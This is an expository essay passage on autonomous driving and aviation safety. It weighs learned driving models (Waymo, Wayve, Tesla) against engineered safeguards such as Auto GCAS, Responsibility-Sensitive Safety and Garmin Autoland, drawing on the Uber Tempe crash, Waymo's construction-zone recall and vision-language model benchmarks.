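The full foundation model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo first adapts it into a "teacher" that drives well, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce what the teacher does, a process called distillation. Waymo says the student keeps the teacher's superior performance, but gives no figures for rare scenes. A student can closely match its teacher on average and still handle burning vehicles less well, because such scenes are too rare to affect the average much. In the car, a separate validation layer checks each trajectory the student proposes.

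Waymo adapts the same foundation model for two other purposes. The Simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, so if the car brakes, the driver behind responds. In a replayed recording, the other vehicles would move as they originally did, whatever the car did. The Critic evaluates the driving. Together they allow reinforcement learning, in which the student model tries actions in simulation and training makes the actions that score well more likely.

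The Critic also searches recordings from the real fleet for poor driving. When it finds some, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the driving software on it, tests the new version in simulation and reviews its safety before release. The cars' driverless journeys now supply far more data than human drivers do.

This effectively corrects mistakes that the Critic detects, but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model and may share its gaps. If the model has not learned that a certain object is dangerous, the car may drive too close to it, the Simulator may show no harm, and the Critic may flag nothing. Waymo also collects complaints from riders and local residents, which are valuable because they do not come from the model.

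### Knowledge that driving logs lack

Most recorded driving is uneventful. A fleet might cover millions of miles without passing a burning car, but the web has many pictures and descriptions of fires, including what happens to people who get too close. A model trained to predict that material learns how fire, smoke, fuel and people are typically related. Fine-tuning it to use this knowledge in driving should then take far fewer examples than teaching it about fire from scratch.

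Pretraining is a serious reply to Marcus and Davis, who wanted developers to build in basic knowledge of objects and people, because it supplies much of that knowledge without anyone writing it down. It does not guarantee that the knowledge will affect how the car drives. A model may describe a hazard correctly yet help produce a trajectory that fails to account for it, so tests on unusual scenes have to examine the car's behavior as well as the model's descriptions. NVIDIA has tried to link the two by training a driving model on causal explanations.

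Video pretraining can also give self-driving cars simulated practice. Waymo (2026) built a simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data that matches the images. Engineers can simulate a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, even if the fleet has never encountered them. They can also rerun a real encounter with one change, for example to test whether the car could safely have proceeded instead of yielding.

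Such a rerun comes close to answering the causal question of what would have happened otherwise, but the answer is only as accurate as the simulator. Nobody has a collection of lidar recordings of tornadoes to check the simulator against. If a simulated elephant stands still when a real one would charge, the car will learn the wrong response.

The builders also expect steady gains from scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving, to predict how traffic would move and plan the car's own path. Performance followed a power law, which for the training error has roughly this form:

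error ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Under such a law, each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 5%, to take an invented figure, ten doublings would use about a thousand times as much computing and remove about 40% of the error. The models also improved in closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions affect what happens next.

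Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, nearly nine times the whole dataset in Waymo's experiment, but Tesla has to pick out the small part worth learning from. Smooth improvement in average performance is evidence for the builders' view, but the average mostly reflects ordinary driving. It could keep improving while the car still mishandled some situation that occurs once in ten million miles.

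### A disagreement among the builders

Tesla and Wayve favour a purely end-to-end design. Waymo tried this and decided against it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and a car cannot "hit refresh". Kendall agrees that more data will not eliminate hallucinations and that the architecture has to be safe by design. But he thinks that combining a learned driver with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds".

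Both men have a commercial interest in their position. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record. Understanding AI argues that the two sides exaggerate their differences, since Waymo trains its three parts together and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Still, Waymo, which has by far the most driverless experience in the United States, relies on learning for nearly all of its driving but does not trust learning alone. That supports the claim that data can teach a car a great deal of what it needs, but that developers still have to check the result by other means. This is a weaker claim than Wayve and Tesla make in their publicity.

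### Driving in unfamiliar cities

If a network has learned general principles of driving, it should cope in places where it has never trained. Wayve tested this in 2025 by taking one model to more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without retraining it for any of them. Wayve (2026) reports that it had no earlier data from 219 of the cities, and under 10 kilometres of driving from 260. However, the model's training data came from over 70 countries, so few of the new cities were in unfamiliar countries.

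Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the conditions for the first 90 cities. The car drove for more than 10,000 hours without high-definition maps, half of them in dense urban areas, and its routes included Swiss hairpins and the back streets of Yokohama. A human supervised throughout, but neither announcement reports how often that person had to take over. The tour therefore shows that the model can drive in many places, but not how long it could do so alone.

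Wayve did train its model on local data for its earlier move from Britain to the United States. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that the model approached its British level of performance after 500 hours of American driving data, which Wayve collected in eight weeks. By then the model had learned to turn right on red and merge onto freeways. Training on a mix of data from Britain, the United States and Germany also gave better results in each country than training on local data alone. One would expect this if some of what the model learns is general, although James does not say how Wayve measured performance.

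Academic researchers run smaller tests, but they publish their failures. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end research model, only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The path error below is the distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's.

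| Place | Path error | Collision rate | Collision rate with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The last column shows the results when the model adjusted itself during the test. This improved performance in every district, but it always recovered less than half of the performance lost since Boston.

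A different remedy is to let the network practise on a map of the new city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, began with a network that had learned to imitate Boston drivers. In simulated Singapore it reached its destination in only 42% of trials, and some cars drifted to the wrong side of the road. The researchers then filled a simulator of Singapore's streets with copies of the network and let them learn by driving among one another, a method called self-play. The scoring was very simple:

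- reaching the goal: +1
- colliding: −0.75
- leaving the road: −0.75

A further penalty discouraged large changes to the driving the network had learned in Boston, so that it would change only what the new streets required. Its success rate rose to over 90% without any recordings of Singaporean drivers, and its driving also became more like theirs.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving network entirely through self-play, without human examples. The training used real street maps, which the simulator filled with jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and construction zones. A version trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The American-trained version drove on the left there without special instruction, probably because the map shows which way each lane runs.

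These two experiments are good evidence that road conventions need not be hard-coded. They don't test perception, because the simulators give the network the position and speed of nearby road users directly. Wang and colleagues' scenarios also lasted only nine seconds, and a success rate of just over 90% on those would be far too low for a real street. Together with the SparseDrive results, the experiments suggest that a network transfers well when its training is varied or it can practise on the new streets, and badly when it has only imitated driving in one city.

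Tesla's progress shows that a system can drive in many places long before it is reliable enough to drive unsupervised. Its supervised system drives on roads all over the United States. But Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 2 million miles unsupervised by October 2026, mostly in small, low-speed zones. Tesla now expects to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, at first only inside its robotaxi zones.

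### Learned pilots

The most demanding flights by learned controllers have been military. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, controllers that had learned air combat by reinforcement learning in simulation flew the real aircraft. In September 2023, one fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not say who won, but it said that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights.

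The project included 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while the software flew it. The Air Force then began converting several ordinary F-16s for similar tests, and DARPA started a programme on combat beyond visual range.

The flights showed that a controller trained in simulation can handle a real jet close to its limits, against an opponent who reacts. Air combat also requires some anticipation. But the task had a clear score, and people had chosen the opponent, the airspace and the training rules in advance. The controller did not have to decide whether to fight, or work out why an engine had failed. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. Successes often do not carry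 over either, so a dogfighting controller's performance is little evidence of how a vision-language model would manage an airliner emergency.

Baomar and Bentley's civilian autopilot also learned to fly from pilots, but its training was simpler. The network took in airspeed, altitude, attitude and position, and learned to produce the pilots' control movements. Baomar told Kelvey that it could handle situations that were not in its training, including landings in extreme weather. The best-known example is crosswinds of 50 to 70 knots, which the standard autopilot could not handle.

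The network did control the aircraft in conditions beyond its training examples. However, airlines generally stop landing large jets when the crosswind exceeds about 40 knots. A captain told of a 70-knot crosswind would normally divert, and would attempt the landing only if the aircraft could not reach anywhere better. The experiment began after the decision to land, so it tested how well the network could land but not whether it would recognize that it should divert.

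The pilot and columnist Peter Garrison thinks learning can prepare a computer for emergencies as well. In FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless*, he argues that aircraft obey known physical laws, so a computer can rehearse a volcanic ash cloud or a burning wing thousands of times before it meets one. Human pilots get far less practice. He addresses one of the hardest cases for his view, the DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics near Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. A pilot travelling as a passenger helped steer it to the runway using only thrust from the two remaining engines, and pilots who later tried to repeat the landing in simulators failed.

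A later event supports Garrison. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, a close relative of the DC-10, using software that controlled the plane with engine thrust alone. The software was conventional and had learned nothing from data, but it showed that a computer can perform an extraordinary feat of piloting once engineers know it is needed.

A network trained in a simulator cannot practise every combination of failures. An aircraft with 1,000 parts that can fail has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million sets of three, and the Qantas A380 reported 53 faults at once. The network would have to generalise from the combinations it had practised, and its model of a torn wing might be wrong. Garrison would score each simulated flight by its outcome, from a safe landing to a crash. That works well when everyone's interests coincide. But when the choice is between a busy road and a field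 that the aircraft may not reach, someone has to decide how much the people on the ground count before the flight can be scored.

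## The case that safety can be engineered without these capacities

Many safety engineers think a vehicle can be safe without understanding much. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the route, maintenance, operator and rules as well as the software. Passenger lifts, for example, once had human attendants and now run without them, though a lift understands nothing. It moves only between fixed rails, a lock keeps it still while the doors are open, and a mechanical brake grips the rails if it falls too fast.

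Engineers apply the same methods to vehicles. They narrow the operational design domain, duplicate equipment, limit what the controller can do, and provide a safe fallback for when something fails.

Duplication works well against random faults. If two independent sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the standards for airliner autoland require two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. But this calculation doesn't hold if the faults have a common cause. Two copies of one neural network will misread the same strange scene in the same way, so a backup that works on a different principle is more useful. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, also warn that redundancy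 may not be the best remedy for AI, because AI can fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ways.

Engineers also treat the human as a possible source of failure. Anna Dietrich, an aircraft certification consultant, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it removes errors in the exchange between person and machine. Modern engine controllers already work this way, and they manage fuel flow and power more consistently than a pilot could. The Asiana crash at San Francisco involved this kind of error, because the pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

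### Ethical use instead of an ethical machine

Hobbs and Li argue that people should make the moral decisions, and that developers should aim for ethical use of AI. They think designing an ethical AI "may be practically impossible", and that talk of AI behaving ethically creates unrealistic expectations. They define ethics as the rules that societies make for the moral and just use of technology. The people who design, approve and operate a system can follow such rules from the first idea onwards.

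The operator of a cargo drone, for example, could plan its route over a river and farmland, avoid the school, and list the fields where it may land if the engine fails. In an emergency, the drone would only have to pick the nearest field on the list. The people who made the moral decision would have had time to think and consult the residents, and they would be accountable for the result.

Hobbs and Li also point out that cultures disagree about ethics. They cite the Moral Machine, an MIT project that asked the public what a driverless car should do in various crashes and found that answers differed between groups. They therefore suggest polling a system's users during development.

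Hobbs and Li cite the legend of the Golem of Prague, a protector that misinterpreted its instructions, as a warning against believing that people can anticipate every scenario. Their own approach faces the same difficulty, because a plan for ethical use also depends on anticipation. If the operator lists a field as empty in March and a village holds its fair there in August, the drone will still treat the field as empty unless somebody updates the list. Planning can greatly reduce the number of moral choices left to the vehicle, but it probably can't remove them all.

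### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a simple, verifiable program that overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to take the vehicle out of a safe region. Engineers know completely how the monitor works, so Hobbs and Li call it a white box. They call the controller a black box because engineers can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. They consider this arrangement the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until someone can prove how a neural network will behave.

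The US Air Force has used one on its F-16 fighters since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It contains no machine learning, and the black box it monitors is the human pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the method, which the company developed with the Air Force and NASA:

1. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's position and motion, and a stored digital map gives the height of the terrain.
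2. The software uses data on the aircraft's performance to predict whether it is about to hit the ground.
3. If so, the software waits until the last moment at which a recovery would still work.
4. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the timing. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, and pulling out at n times the force of gravity, loses a height of roughly

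h ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 200 m/s, 30 degrees and 5 g, that is about 137 metres. The aircraft is also falling at 100 metres a second, so if rolling the wings level takes one second, the recovery must begin about 240 metres above flat ground. The calculation is the same whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The monitor needs no causal reasoning about the pilot because the same manoeuvre works in each case.

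Hobbs and Li list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and would switch off a monitor that kept interfering with their missions. In one study, a pilot said a single mistake would probably be enough reason to switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore acts later than a human pilot would.

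The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of these crashes. By 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre over Arizona. The software had already begun the recovery when the student woke and pulled harder. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s, and that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division also gave the number of pilots saved as 13 or more. That number hasn't changed in three years, so it may be out of date. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will soon install the system too.

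These rescues are strong evidence that a machine can prevent deaths without any of the four capacities. But avoiding the ground suits an automatic monitor unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and the sky above a fighter is nearly always safe. Large airliners cannot use the same manoeuvre, since regulations require their structure to withstand only about 2.5 g. Auto GCAS also relies on a pilot to fly the aircraft home afterwards.

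### Calculating a safe following distance

Other vehicles on the road have their own drivers, so a monitor needs some limit on what those drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS expresses a driver's legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. It covers rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident when possible without causing another.

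To calculate how far a car should stay behind the one in front, the model assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes less hard than the front car. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before stopping, minus the distance the front car covers:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

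where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most it will accelerate during that time
- b_r is the least it will brake afterwards
- b_f is the most the front car will brake.

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

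| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, at its original speed while responding | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Rear car, extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car, braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| Front car, braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| **Safe gap** | | **40.375 m, or about 40 m** |

Whenever the gap is shorter than this, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. It starts at a safe distance, and each time the distance becomes unsafe, braking either restores a safe distance or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also includes a theorem for two cars approaching each other in one lane,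 where both are responsible for braking.

The RSS formula uses a limit on how hard the driver ahead can brake instead of a prediction of what that driver will do. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that this worst-case assumption means the car doesn't have to estimate what other road users intend. Wayve and Tesla, by contrast, want a network to learn why the driver ahead might brake.

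However, this is the worst case only if the chosen numbers hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof "breaks" if the front car brakes harder than b_f. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, it doesn't travel the 25 metres given in the table, so the safe gap would have been about 65 metres. A rear car 40 metres behind that responded only as well as the formula requires would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). A car that braked at 8 m/s² without speeding up first would stop about 5 metres short, so the formula does leave some margin.

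Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would disrupt normal traffic, because the rear car would have to treat every moving vehicle as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. If a patch of ice cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is on dry road, the safe gap rises to about 95 metres. The rear car therefore has to detect the ice to use the right value.

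The guarantee also covers only crashes that the car would cause. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. The calculation also depends on the sensors detecting the car ahead, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat as a separate problem and address with independent sensing systems.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland automates a whole landing. The Air Current reports that it was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped responding to controllers, and nearly four hours later the aircraft crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard.

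Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent function engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which chose to land at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. En route, a synthetic voice broadcast the aircraft's position, its destination and the words "pilot incapacitation". The aircraft flew a wide circle, lined up with the runway, lowered its flaps and wheels, landed, braked to a stop and shut down its engines.

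Both pilots were in fact conscious. Their company said they had left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not switch off only some of its functions. They monitored the system and were ready to take over. But they could not change radio frequency while Autoland was on, so they could speak only on the emergency channel. The tower controller assumed the King Air had no working radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway.

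The controller's help mattered because Autoland cannot detect other aircraft. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which describes the versions certified in 2020, it also doesn't check notices about closed runways, detect people or equipment on the runway, or change its route when controllers tell it to. It broadcasts a mayday call and then waits 25 seconds for controllers to clear the way. The Air Current reports that it cannot break off a landing and try again, known as going around. Autoland can do without much common sense because it relies on the common sense of everyone nearby. This is reasonable for a rare emergency, but it would not work if every aircraft at a busy airport flew that way.

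Garmin's safety case for Autoland assumed that the crew could not fly. Without help, the aircraft would then probably crash, so even an imperfect system is a great improvement. The FAA and EASA therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of airliner autoland. If Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings, an invented figure, it would save 999 of every 1,000 aircraft whose pilots had collapsed. But at the same failure rate, it would fail 250 times a year if it made every landing for 2,500 aircraft that each flew 100 times a year.

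The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, and the FAA opened an inquiry into the Colorado landing. Dietrich told The Air Current that accountability "can only reside with a human actor", or an organisation of them. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had failed, even though the manual omitted facts such as the system's inability to go around. Autoland's use would then not have been ethical in Hobbs and Li's sense, because the pilots would have been held responsible for a system they lacked the information to supervise.

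Regulators have continued to approve Autoland. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports four new certifications in 2026. Two were for single-engine turboprops, the Epic E1000 AX and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO. The other two were for the Embraer Phenom 300EV and the HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engine jets to have the system. Garmin expects to add four more models in 2027. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real activation. That one success shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but it is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

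### Outside the design conditions

Critics reply that a vehicle with no human in charge has to detect when it has left the conditions its engineers designed for. Auto GCAS needs an accurate map and a sound aircraft, RSS needs other drivers to stay within the assumed limits, and Autoland needs a GPS signal. If one of these conditions fails and the vehicle doesn't detect the failure, its safety guarantee no longer applies.

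Some failures are easy to detect. A receiver can report that it has lost GPS, and slipping wheels suggest ice. Engineers can add a check for every condition they think of, but they will miss some. Garmin's safety case did not cover a conscious crew leaving Autoland on, though this did no harm in Colorado. But after the engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, stored performance data would no longer have described the aircraft correctly, and a monitor that relied on those data might have commanded a manoeuvre that the damaged wing could not withstand. To prevent this, the software would have had to detect that its model of the aircraft was wrong, which was part of the crew's causal reasoning.

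A car can often do without that kind of diagnosis. If its sensors give conflicting readings or it can't classify an object, it can slow down, stop and wait for remote assistance. This approach handles Cummings's example of the juggler at the junction well, because the car can avoid hitting him without identifying what he is doing. Stopping works less well as a safeguard when a dangerous scene looks normal, since nothing prompts the car to stop. And if the car stops too readily, it may block an ambulance or cause a collision behind it.

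An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If Autoland loses GPS, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns, according to the FAA. If the signal never returned and nobody aboard could fly, the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel. The underlying conventional software can also fail. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

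Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping an aircraft within gliding distance of prepared landing sites, or by fitting a parachute. Cirrus credits the parachutes on its light aircraft with saving 270 lives since 2002, The Air Current reports. A parachute works even if no one knows what has gone wrong, though the aircraft may come down on a road or a house. These methods suit small cargo aircraft and air taxis on short, fixed routes. A long-haul airliner is far too heavy for any existing parachute, and it often flies beyond gliding distance of any runway.

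## Whether AI copes with situations nobody prepared it for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was primitive by today's standards, but investigators could reconstruct nearly every step it took, which makes the crash a useful case for studying missing common sense. A vehicle that mishandles a strange scene may have failed to perceive what was there, lacked the everyday knowledge needed to understand it, or drawn the wrong conclusion despite perceiving the scene correctly and having that knowledge.

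### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked from the car's recordings. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show and looking down. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away.

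| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Clear of the car |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
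| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of following that lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed without them, so it usually treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record of positions to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist, although she was walking across it the whole time.

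The program assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's speed to predict that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The software then held off braking for one second, a pause Uber's engineers had added because they were worried about false alarms. They relied on the operator to act in the meantime. By the end of the pause, the car could not avoid her within its braking limits, and the engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph.

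The program's perception was poor but good enough to predict Herzberg's path. The sensors detected her position throughout, and anyone who sees something moving steadily across a road expects it to keep moving, even without knowing what it is. The program failed mainly at inference, because it discarded the evidence of her movement. It also lacked the knowledge, which every driver has, that people cross outside crosswalks, and this made the failure worse.

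A correct prediction would have helped even 2.5 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second, which would have stopped the car in about 42 metres. To make that prediction, it only needed to keep a record of Herzberg's earlier positions, even if it could not classify her.

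Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it cannot prevent a crash. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, made after its engineers had studied the crash closely. The crash is strong evidence that hand-written assumptions can leave out something every adult knows, but we can infer little from it about networks that learn how people move from millions of examples.

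### Waymo and the closed freeways

A failure from 2026 is more informative about current systems. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis, all capable of driverless freeway trips, because they could drive into construction zones at speed. Waymo lists 13 events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and cars did so five more times on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into lanes where work was under way.

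Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars also passed flashing lights. An earlier recall involved cars that passed stopped school buses.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, but in describing the defect it blamed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. It said the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. They may have failed to read the signs, which would be a failure of perception, or read them without connecting them to the ramp ahead, which would be a failure of knowledge. Nobody outside the company can tell which. The Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones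 but entered anyway because they rated another hazard as worse, which would be a failure of inference. A human driver might also swerve into a coned-off lane to avoid a merging lorry, and might be right to, but seven cars entering in one day suggests that similar scenes triggered the same fault in their shared software.

In its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and new operating procedures. The amended filing of 2 July gives the details. The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

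The first two changes improve the car's judgement. The others make the car safer when its judgement fails, as the safety engineers recommend. These may matter more, because a list of planned closures still works if the car misreads the sign.

Waymo's engineers had prepared the cars for construction zones in general, but the cars still mishandled particular ones. Much of the long tail of rare situations probably consists of familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements.

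### Collecting rare scenes

Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how rarely such scenes occur in *WOD-E2E*. They searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs using hand-written filters and AI models that interpret images and text. Human reviewers then discarded the ordinary clips, which left about 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Their public dataset contains 4,021 clips in 11 groups, including construction, special vehicles, and obstacles such as furniture or animals. One clip shows a flock of birds in the road, and another shows a falling scooter.

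Scoring a model on such clips is difficult. The usual measure is the distance between the model's planned path and the recorded vehicle's path, but this penalises a model that passes an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it safely on the right. Counting simulated collisions doesn't work well either, because somebody would have to label the future path of every bird. Xu and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate, from 0 to 10, three possible five-second paths for each scene, and they score a model by how closely its plan matches the paths the experts preferred.

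This is a sensible way to grade problems with several good answers, but the car never carries out the plan being graded, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles the results of its own mistakes. The search also relied on labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so apart from some clips that people picked by hand, the clips will tend to show odd arrangements of things the software can already detect. Once the clips are public, developers can also prepare for them.

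### Answers without a picture

Vision-language models are the most likely source of common sense for vehicles because they have learned from much more than driving. But a model can give a sensible answer about a street without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about driving scenes. They gave 12 models the original images, versions damaged in 15 ways (such as by fog or a failed camera), and completely black images.

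On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right answer 59.0% of the time with the images and 59.5% when black images replaced them. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people who saw the images scored 93.3%. The questions gave the model clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the picture, since a car straight ahead is usually going straight.

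GPT-4o scored 59% with both the real images and black ones, so its score is no evidence that it used the real images, although it may have. Other models depended on the images. The larger version of Qwen2-VL, a Chinese open model, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them.

Xie and colleagues also found that a model may detect a problem without reporting it. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types of damage. They attribute such drops to models becoming less certain, and some answers stated that the image was too poor to judge from. A vehicle operating without humans would have to report a failed camera without being asked.

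GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones can also score well on visual tests without seeing the images or video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on a video understanding test without seeing any video. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) concludes that accuracy on standard tests can overstate how well a model uses the details of an image.

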